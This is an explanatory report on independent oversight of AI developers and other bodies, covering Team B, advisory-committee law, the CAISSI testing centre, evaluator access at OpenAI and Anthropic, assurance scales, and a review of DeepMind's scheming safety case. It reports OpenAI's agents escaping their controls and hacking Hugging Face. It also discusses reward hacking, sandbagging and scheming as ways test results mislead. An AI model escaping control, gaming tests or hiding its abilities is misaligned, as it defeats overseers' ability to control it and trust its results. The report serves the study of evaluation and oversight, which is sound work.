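A panel that is independent of the people it reviews can also have a bias of its own. In the mid-1970s, some of President Ford's intelligence advisers believed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was underrating the Soviet Union. They wanted outsiders to write a rival to the National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgment of Soviet nuclear forces. CIA director William Colby refused, saying he could hardly see how an improvised group would do a more thorough job than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to try the idea in 1976.

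The outsiders, 16 of them according to the Wikipedia article *Team B*, got access to the secret evidence behind the official estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led those who examined Soviet aims. The outsiders met the usual tests of independence, since they didn't work for the CIA's analysts and had no old forecasts of their own to protect, but officials had recruited them for their existing doubts about the estimates. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, describes the membership as hardline.

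Their main charge was that the analysts "mirror-imaged", meaning they assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. They traced the official estimates from 1962 to 1975 and offered their own account of what Moscow wanted. In the report, which the CIA has since released, they acknowledged that twelve weeks at most was clearly too little time to digest a vast amount of material and that the result had flaws, but they were still confident in their criticisms.

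The exercise was very influential. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, promoted the report, although Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, condemned it. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) finds that Team B's conclusions affected later American intelligence estimates, which described the Soviet Union as rejecting American ideas of strategic stability. People who feared that Moscow was becoming able to destroy American missiles in a surprise attack drew on the same view.

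Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cold War, reviewed the episode after most of the records became public and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. He wrote that on several important points Team B had "corrected" official estimates that were already right. Its report described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and forecast that Soviet factories would probably produce the Backfire bomber in substantial numbers. A critic quoted in the Wikipedia article calls the report's conclusions wildly inaccurate. Podvig argues that the outcome of a surprise attack would have been so uncertain that the theoretical ability to launch one probably couldn't have gained the Soviet Union anything.

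The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, still defends the exercise. Its *From the Archives* (2025) credits the exercise with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, by warning analysts against mirror-imaging, political pressure and looking at each weapons programme in isolation. This doesn't really contradict Garthoff, because analysts can have bad habits and still estimate bomber numbers more accurately than their critics. A panel's influence is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

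Bush's experiment used only one team of challengers, so everyone could guess which way the correction would go. This flaw was fairly easy to fix. If officials wanted to test the estimates, they could have recruited another team that suspected the CIA of exaggerating Soviet strength, given it the same files and the same twelve weeks, and compared the results.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

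The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that a president or federal agency sets up or uses to get advice from outsiders. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. The agency must also guard against improper influence over the advice, whether from special interests or from whoever appointed the members. Each committee needs a written charter, which lapses after two years unless renewed, and a federal official must approve the agenda and attend the meetings.

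Meetings are normally open to the public, with advance notice. The agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons, which may include the need to protect classified information or trade secrets. A committee that meets in private must still publish a summary of its activities at least once a year, as far as secrecy allows. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers worked under these rules.

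Several kinds of restricted-access panel escape them:

- The Act exempts committees that the CIA sets up or uses, which is why Team B had no legal duty to be balanced.
- It doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees, so a government testing institute can fall outside it.
- The National Academies, which advise the government on science, follow a lighter set of rules of their own.
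- Courts have tended to leave out groups that a private contractor assembles and manages. JASON seems to fall under this exception.
- Experts who advise a company are outside the Act altogether, even if the government later relies on what they found.

The Act does little to protect members from the person who appointed them. In April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the whole Defense Policy Board, which advises him on strategy, saying he wanted the Pentagon's advisers to match the administration's priorities. He didn't name the 15 new members until June 2026, according to La Opinión's *El Pentágono, luego de un año, anuncia una nueva Junta de Política* (2026). One of them, Marc Andreessen, co-founded an investment firm with stakes in OpenAI and in several companies that hold Pentagon contracts. Truthout's *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board* counted at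 least eight members with close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. It also cited a 2003 study which found that nine of the board's 30 members then had ties to defence contractors.

Officials can also replace a whole committee instead of its members. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has folded the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into a new body. Its first chair, Milan Nikolich, was a senior Pentagon research official from 2018 to 2020 (Edwards, 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*).

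"Fairly balanced" is a loose phrase, and courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce it. A new case may test whether they can. *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported on November 3 that watchdog groups had asked a federal judge to strike down a Pentagon committee on the future of warfare. The groups say officials stacked it with contractors who have conflicts of interest and with people who share the officials' views. They could sue only because the committee's existence and membership are public, whereas nobody could have sued over Team B in time to make a difference.

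### Who pays and picks the AI evaluators

AI companies usually pick their own reviewers and sometimes pay them, as Anthropic does with Accenture. METR declines fees from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. This is sensible, since a small non-profit would otherwise have to pay the companies to test their models. But METR still has reason to keep the companies' goodwill, because they can do without outside evaluations altogether (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

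METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with making its recent hiring possible. Donors can also distort findings, since people who fund research on catastrophic AI risks may be readier to pay for alarming results than for dull ones. METR's first report on the AI agents inside four companies doesn't seem to have been written solely to please donors. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small operation without human permission but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively looking.

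METR works with four companies, which gives it an advantage somewhat like JASON's in having several sponsors. If one company dropped out of the next exercise, readers would notice its absence. When DARPA stopped sponsoring JASON, another Pentagon office could pay the same scientists to do the same work. But if OpenAI shut METR out, METR couldn't learn anything about OpenAI's models from its access to Google's.

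Career independence is probably the hardest kind to get in AI. Few people have worked closely with the most advanced models, and most of them learned to do so at the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has also hired people straight from doctoral programmes, who have fewer loyalties to past employers but may well want a job at one of these companies later. JASON could insist on tenured professors because universities had many good physicists. An AI panel with the same rule would exclude many of the people who know how these systems behave inside a company.

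It would still help to require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine, publish the names of their former employers, and agree not to work for the company for a year afterwards. The waiting period would have the biggest drawback, because some good candidates would turn the work down.

### CAISSI and the White House

Government testers don't depend on company money, but they work for politicians. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

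In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISSI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request was related to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor left after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since.

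In June, officials including the national cyber director told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the new executive order into effect, though it continued testing internally. By November it still wasn't publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

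This closeness plausibly helps, because findings are useless if nobody with authority reads them, and CAISI had been losing influence. A national security memo in June described the threats from AI and named security officials but didn't mention the centre. Some people told the Associated Press that direct access to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The closer relationship hasn't yet brought it a permanent director.

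The argument against is that the White House could tone down or bury findings that trouble the AI industry or the president. The centre's formal protection against this has also weakened. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) reports that on August 19 the Commerce Department removed from its scientific integrity policy a commitment that nobody would suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. The concern then was about census figures, but the policy covers every agency in the department, so presumably CAISSI as well. Being close to a president doesn't protect advisers either. Richard Nixon abolished his own Science Advisory Committee in 1973 after some members publicly opposed his plans.

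OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to have more money and support, which is a little odd because the centre examines OpenAI. The company may value competent tests, prefer a civilian office to security agencies that could slow its releases, or both.

CAISSI's silence about its findings seems more worrying than its closeness to the government. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of its government and publishes some of its results, so a testing centre can influence ministers and still make some of its work public. If someone at the White House softened one of CAISSI's unpublished findings, the only outsider likely to know would be the company whose model was involved, and it would have little reason to complain.

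## Getting access to secret material, systems and staff

Even a fully independent panel can't judge evidence it never sees. Companies often say they offer "deep access", which could mean a thousand documents and no conversations with staff, or a week with the system and no documents. Reviewers do better to ask for six things separately and check which ones they have before they start.

- Documents, such as policies, minutes, incident reports and risk assessments, are the easiest to hand over, but they contain only what their writers chose to record. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, much of the evidence that the company cited was already in the public version.
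- Raw data are the logs, transcripts and measurements behind the documents. Reviewers who have them can redo the analysis and notice what a summary left out.
- A working system lets reviewers run tests of their own. They also need proof that it is the version in use, since a company could quite innocently supply last month's model.
- Staff know things that nobody wrote down, including which documents are worth requesting. They "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.
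- Time limits how much of the rest reviewers can use. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.
- Freedom to look without asking means that reviewers can open a folder or visit a building without giving a reason. Without it they can request only the files they know about, and each request shows the reviewed party what they suspect.

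Access to plenty of material doesn't make up for too little time to review it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, they were first given two days on site, later extended to six. They still had more raw data than they could read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had far worse judgment than human researchers.

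### How the Energy Department narrowed its safety board's access

A reviewed party can also take access away after a review has begun. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, advises the energy secretary on safety at the sites that make, store and dismantle American nuclear weapons. The law entitled the board to "ready access" to the facilities, staff and information it considered necessary. This reversed the usual need-to-know rule by letting the board decide what it needed, rather than the Energy Department.

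In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which told its officials and contractors how to deal with the board. The order excluded the department's lower-hazard nuclear facilities. It defined the public the board was meant to protect as people outside a site's boundary, which left out everyone who worked inside. It also let officials withhold drafts and other documents written before a decision was made, and gave them more control over what contractors told the board.

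The department said it was replacing an old manual and clarifying responsibilities. Protecting drafts has some merit, since engineers may argue more frankly if outsiders won't read them. But a board that sees the papers only after a decision can do little to improve it. Excluding workers is harder to defend, because they are the most likely to be near an accident.

The Department of Energy couldn't repeal the board's right of access, so it issued an order redefining the terms that right depended on. The board held public hearings and told the energy secretary in September 2018 that the order conflicted with the law, but it could not make him withdraw it.

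Congress settled most of the argument in the defence act for 2020. The act changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and made protecting employees and contractors part of the board's safety mission. The secretary can still refuse people who lack a clearance or have no need for the information, but he must put any refusal of a written request in writing. Both the department and the board must report such refusals to Congress twice a year. The department revised its order in June 2020, and in 2022 it signed an agreement with the board on how to work together.

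Congress took 19 months to act, and the board worked under the narrower rules until then. An AI evaluator in the same position would have only a contract to rely on, and the company might not renew it. Evaluators could still copy the easiest part of the remedy, a shared list of refused requests. Readers could see what kind of material a company had withheld without learning the secret itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

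CNA reported in October that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, and found flaws in how the company monitors its agents. Anthropic announced METR's six-person team on October 15 and, according to CNA, is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, with METR in the top tier and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. Apollo and METR will look for models that work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the OpenAI post that set out each group's task, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*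 quotes the terms at greater length.

| Engagement | What the evaluators can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 (one researcher each) | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Escorts on site; OpenAI devices that never left the premises |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | For SecureBio, one chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons |
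| Anthropic's second tier | More information than the first tier | Less than employee-like access |
| Anthropic's third tier, October 15 (six METR staff) | Office space, company laptops and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 16 (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Staff from an approved list; OpenAI can withhold things for security, commercial or technical reasons |
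| METR at OpenAI, November 16 | Saved versions of a model, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 16 (six weeks) | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
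| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 16 | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Few published details |

METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners.

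OpenAI's terms are worse in some respects, but they let METR set its own priorities within the one reinforcement learning run it is studying and test versions of the model from different points in training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it is a likely source of misbehaviour. This access gives METR a better way to find that misbehaviour than reading a finished report. But if METR finds a problem that seems to come from an earlier run, it may have no right to investigate that run.

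### The argument over "employee-like access"

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that promise.

Von Arx complained that the assessors' tasks were very narrow. OpenAI had partly conceded this in a footnote to its announcement, acknowledging that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. According to thezvi, METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for checking key safety claims.

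Von Arx also objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. In a general response, OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The approved lists of staff seem to be a more serious problem than the lack of Slack. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before they have a substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an unlisted engineer with bad news, because the company would have to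 know about the conversation before it took place. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove most of this difficulty.

thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and regards this as an evaluator's main job. OpenAI says that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other technology companies signed in September. thezvi finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Even so, the same post calls the four groups good choices and welcomes the investigations as a first step.

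OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise as most people would understand it. "Employee-like" was always a loose standard because employees' access is limited too, and a junior engineer may see very little. METR suggested a better standard in October, when it wrote, according to Mother Jones, that evaluators should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of "an employee studying similar questions". METR's access to data from the big training run may come close to that, but Apollo's access to people doesn't, since OpenAI researchers presumably don't need a list to talk to colleagues.

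### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside reviewers.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he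 had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned the remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI rejects this account. It told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It also said nobody had lost a job for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports these statements and the recommendations the three sent to the company's leaders. The recommendations were that OpenAI keep its promise about embedded assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models and let its researchers continue talking openly to outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with them.

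The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four groups in November, though on a narrower task than METR had wanted.

OpenAI's statements don't identify the information or the procedures, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. The company may have legal reasons for saying so little, as thezvi acknowledges. If the researchers did leak secrets, that would be serious for evaluators too, because companies won't open their files to outsiders if their own staff ignore the rules for sharing them.

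This will probably harm later reviews, whoever is right. OpenAI's employees have seen a colleague who was employed to talk to METR lose his job, apparently for doing so, and they don't know exactly what he did that wasn't allowed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a dedicated liaison to coordinate outside evaluations, but good candidates may now hesitate to take such a job. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could specify which material employees need permission to share, and protect anyone who honestly answers an approved assessor's question.

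### Hiding things within the rules

A reviewed party could hide a problem without breaking its agreement. It could accept a scope that narrowly excludes the problem, fill the approved list with its most contented employees, or deliver too many files in the last week for anyone to read. Its managers could stop writing things down. It could also have lawyers run the inquiry into an embarrassing incident, which might make the results legally privileged and so off limits even to METR at Anthropic.

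The three former OpenAI researchers argue that the company's November terms make concealment easy, but they haven't shown that OpenAI has used them to conceal anything. Late files and consultations with lawyers after an accident can also have innocent explanations, so reviewers need ways of finding gaps that don't require them to prove a motive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to check whether a company has withheld information. Auditors can draw logs at random instead of accepting a selection, compare private documents with public ones, and give employees a protected channel for reporting what the company left out. They can also compare the computing power used by the company's declared runs with the amount its chips can supply in a month, and ask about the difference. A large enough gap could indicate an undisclosed model. If a company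 refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists. Suppose a company's log contains 40 incidents in which a model broke its rules, and staff interviews reveal 10 incidents, 6 of which are in the log. If the two sources are independent, the log contains about 60% of all incidents. The true total is then around 40 ÷ 0.6, or 67, so about 27 are missing from the log. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch.

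With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It is also probably too low, because people tend both to log and to remember the dramatic incidents, which makes the log look more complete than it is. The method fails if the company picks the interviewees, since it can pick people who know only about the incidents in the log.

### Two scales for access and assurance

In January 2026, two groups of researchers published similarly named scales for describing AI evaluations. Access levels (AL1 to AL3) describe what evaluators get to work with, and AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

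Charnock and colleagues developed the access levels to interpret the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They treat model access, information about the model, and time separately.

At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but can't look inside it. They also get minimal information about how the company built it. At AL2, they get substantial information and can see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At AL3, they can see everything, including the activity inside the model, and can retrain it to find out what it can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when, for instance, the decision to release a model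 depends on the evaluation.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol belongs near the top of AL1. OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a setup guide and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. The railfree version and the raw reasoning are important because they help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do something from one that is refusing to. They still count as black-box access on this scale because METR didn't examine the model's internals.

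Brundage and colleagues proposed the assurance levels. Several of them work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they might one day carry out the audits they recommend.

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks' work, relying heavily on what the company says | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice |
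| AAL-2, moderate | Months of mostly direct evidence | Problems in systems they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with all company activities in scope unless there is a reason to exclude them | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that show any tampering | Evasion techniques that no one has thought of |

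Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think anyone can carry out the top two levels yet. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for the leading AI companies, so cost probably isn't what keeps audits at the lower levels.

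The pilot at OpenAI fits AAL-1. It lasted three weeks and covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. They had better access than evaluators in the scale's standard example of an AAL-1 audit, who only query a model remotely, because they could see internal code. To reach AAL-2, they would have needed months, a wider range of evidence and a chance to test the fixes. METR's longer stay at Anthropic could plausibly reach AAL-2.

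A high score on one scale doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still have little assurance about the company, because it might be running a more dangerous model that the evaluator can't access.

### The security cost of access

Companies have good reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, identifies seven kinds of risk, drawing on consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The most serious risk is probably model theft, in which someone copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and can then run the model without its safeguards. Others are more ordinary, such as stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and accounts that still work after the evaluators have finished.

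Access can expose secrets even if no files leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who test safeguards learn how to defeat them, which is what an attacker would like to know. Those who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. AI companies are especially worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, according to CNA.

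These risks come from different kinds of access, so they don't justify a general reluctance to grant it. A company can't undo the theft of a model, but evaluators can run most of their tests on the company's machines without holding a copy. Private interviews with staff could reveal commercial plans, but they don't give anyone a copy of the model, so model theft isn't a valid reason for a company to restrict them.

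Ordinary precautions address many of the remaining concerns. Companies can issue accounts that expire, record which files people open, and escort visitors, as OpenAI did in the pilot. In company mergers, "clean teams" read confidential papers but stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Evaluators who agree to wait before joining the company they examined could also agree to wait before joining its rivals.

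Some precautions damage the review. An escort who sits in on an interview will hear everything the employee says. A record of the files evaluators open protects the company against theft, but it also shows managers what the evaluators suspect, which removes much of the benefit of being able to look at files without asking. To avoid this, a separate security team could keep the records and consult them only if it had evidence of a leak.

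Secure enclaves may eventually help evaluators get access. These are sealed areas of a computer chip in which evaluators can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried them, but so far only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Governments rely more on vetting, which lets agencies show JASON's members a great deal. OpenAI also approves the individual members of many of its assessors' teams, but still limits what they can see and whom they can meet. A company worried about leaks could instead admit fewer people, vet them more carefully and let them see more. But two or three people can't read very much, as the Hugging Face reviewers found.

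## Testing the evidence

A panel with good access still has to produce a finding it can defend to people who can't see the evidence. Technical reviewers tend to restate the claim they are testing, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and check the weakest item themselves. They then tend to record any disagreement within the panel and state how confident they are.

### From a claim to a finding

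Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR also listed things it was not testing, such as whether Anthropic had kept to the thresholds in its own policies, so its answers don't show that Anthropic complied with them. "Dramatically" is also rather loose, and two reviewers who agreed on all the evidence could disagree about whether a speedup was dramatic.

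Listing the assumptions behind a claim takes more imagination. Suppose a company claims that its model succeeds in no more than 5% of attempts to break into a simulated corporate network. This is reassuring only if the company tested the version it plans to release, the model performed at its full ability, the scoring caught every success, and the simulated network is about as hard to break into as a real one.

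OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common ways for a test score to mislead. A model may find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the work (reward hacking), refuse the task, or have seen the answers in training. It may also recognise the test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging), or the task may be impossible because someone left out a file. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but the errors it describes are real and can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

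The weakest item in the network example is probably the model's effort. OpenAI cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A company that stopped at 10 million could honestly report that its model had failed. Reviewers should therefore repeat the test with a bigger budget and their own tools instead of rereading the company's summary.

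Recording dissent takes little effort and is useful because it shows the decision-maker which assumption to worry about. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper came with the minority's reasons, so officials knew that members disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Smaller teams disagree too. METR's staff had some disagreements over how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

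Reviewers should state their confidence separately for each part of a claim, because a single verdict can hide a concern about one part. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

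### How JASON works

JASON tests claims mainly by arguing about them. In Finkbeiner's 2011 description, its members met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government sponsors. The answers had to include equations and arguments from scientific first principles. Early questions included whether a satellite could detect the heat of a missile launch and whether an underground cave would muffle a nuclear test. The group occasionally did experiments but wouldn't give examples.

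Working from first principles means calculating what well-established physical laws allow, whatever the sponsor's engineers have promised. A rough calculation (not JASON's own) shows why the army's rail gun was so hard to fit on a tank. To fire a 5-kilogram projectile at 2,500 metres per second, the gun must give it ½ × 5 × 2,500² joules of energy, or about 16 million. If a third of the electrical energy reaches the projectile, each shot takes about 47 million joules. A 1,500-horsepower tank engine produces about 1.1 million joules a second, so it would need more than 40 seconds at full power to supply one shot, leaving none for driving.

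The gun's supporters could dispute the one-third figure, but they would find it hard to dispute the rest, which is the method's main attraction. The method needs little secret data, anyone in the room can check it, and it shows which number is worth measuring.

This testing also depends on regular attendance. JASON's members believed that much of the group's value came from long, argumentative discussions, and in 2011 their biggest worry was attendance. One member told Finkbeiner that the work "can't be done casually," but some came for only four days a week, skipped a summer, or attended only for certain studies.

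The method doesn't suit every question. JASON declines to advise on policy and doubts that it can usefully do social science, although sponsors have occasionally asked for help understanding insurgents and terrorists. Sponsors called the members objective and scientifically smart, but also often arrogant and naive. Those faults are predictable in clever people who like working on topics that are new to all of them. A calculation can be correct and still leave out something that every engineer on the project knows. JASON keeps no tally of outcomes, so it may never learn which of its calculations had such gaps.

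### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Nobody can calculate from first principles what a new AI model will be able to do, so reviewers have to judge the developer's tests and the argument that connects those tests to safety.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed it. The work involved people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the safety group SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each of the six spent about one day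 a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers worked from published documents, without restricted access. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. But their method would work equally well with secret material.

The team began by studying how other industries write safety cases. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Together they examined what the case covered and whether its logic held. They modelled the system and identified four ways it could lead to severe harm. Some members then weighed the evidence while others searched for counterexamples, and the team finished by writing three arguments against the case.

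Stripped down, DeepMind's argument ran as follows:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm.

In this form the conclusion follows, so a critic has to attack one of the premises. The reviewers attacked both.

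DeepMind had argued that the model would need stealth to do severe harm, comparing it to an employee. It said ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing such harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the right access made one bad change without using stealth, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

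The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because it falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike example meets that definition. DeepMind could still object that both were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. That objection isn't very strong, because a saboteur could make the same change and would need to hide the intention only until the change took effect.

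The second premise depended on tests that the model had mostly failed. The reviewers asked whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether the model had clearly failed them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. For each claim, they compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

For illustration, suppose a model without dangerous stealth abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them would still fail 40% of the time, because it was holding back or because the tests were unlike real work. Failure is then about 2.4 times (0.95 ÷ 0.40) as likely if the model lacks these abilities. Someone who was 50% confident that the model lacked them should become only about 70% confident after it fails.

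The reviewers published no such figures because they thought the estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

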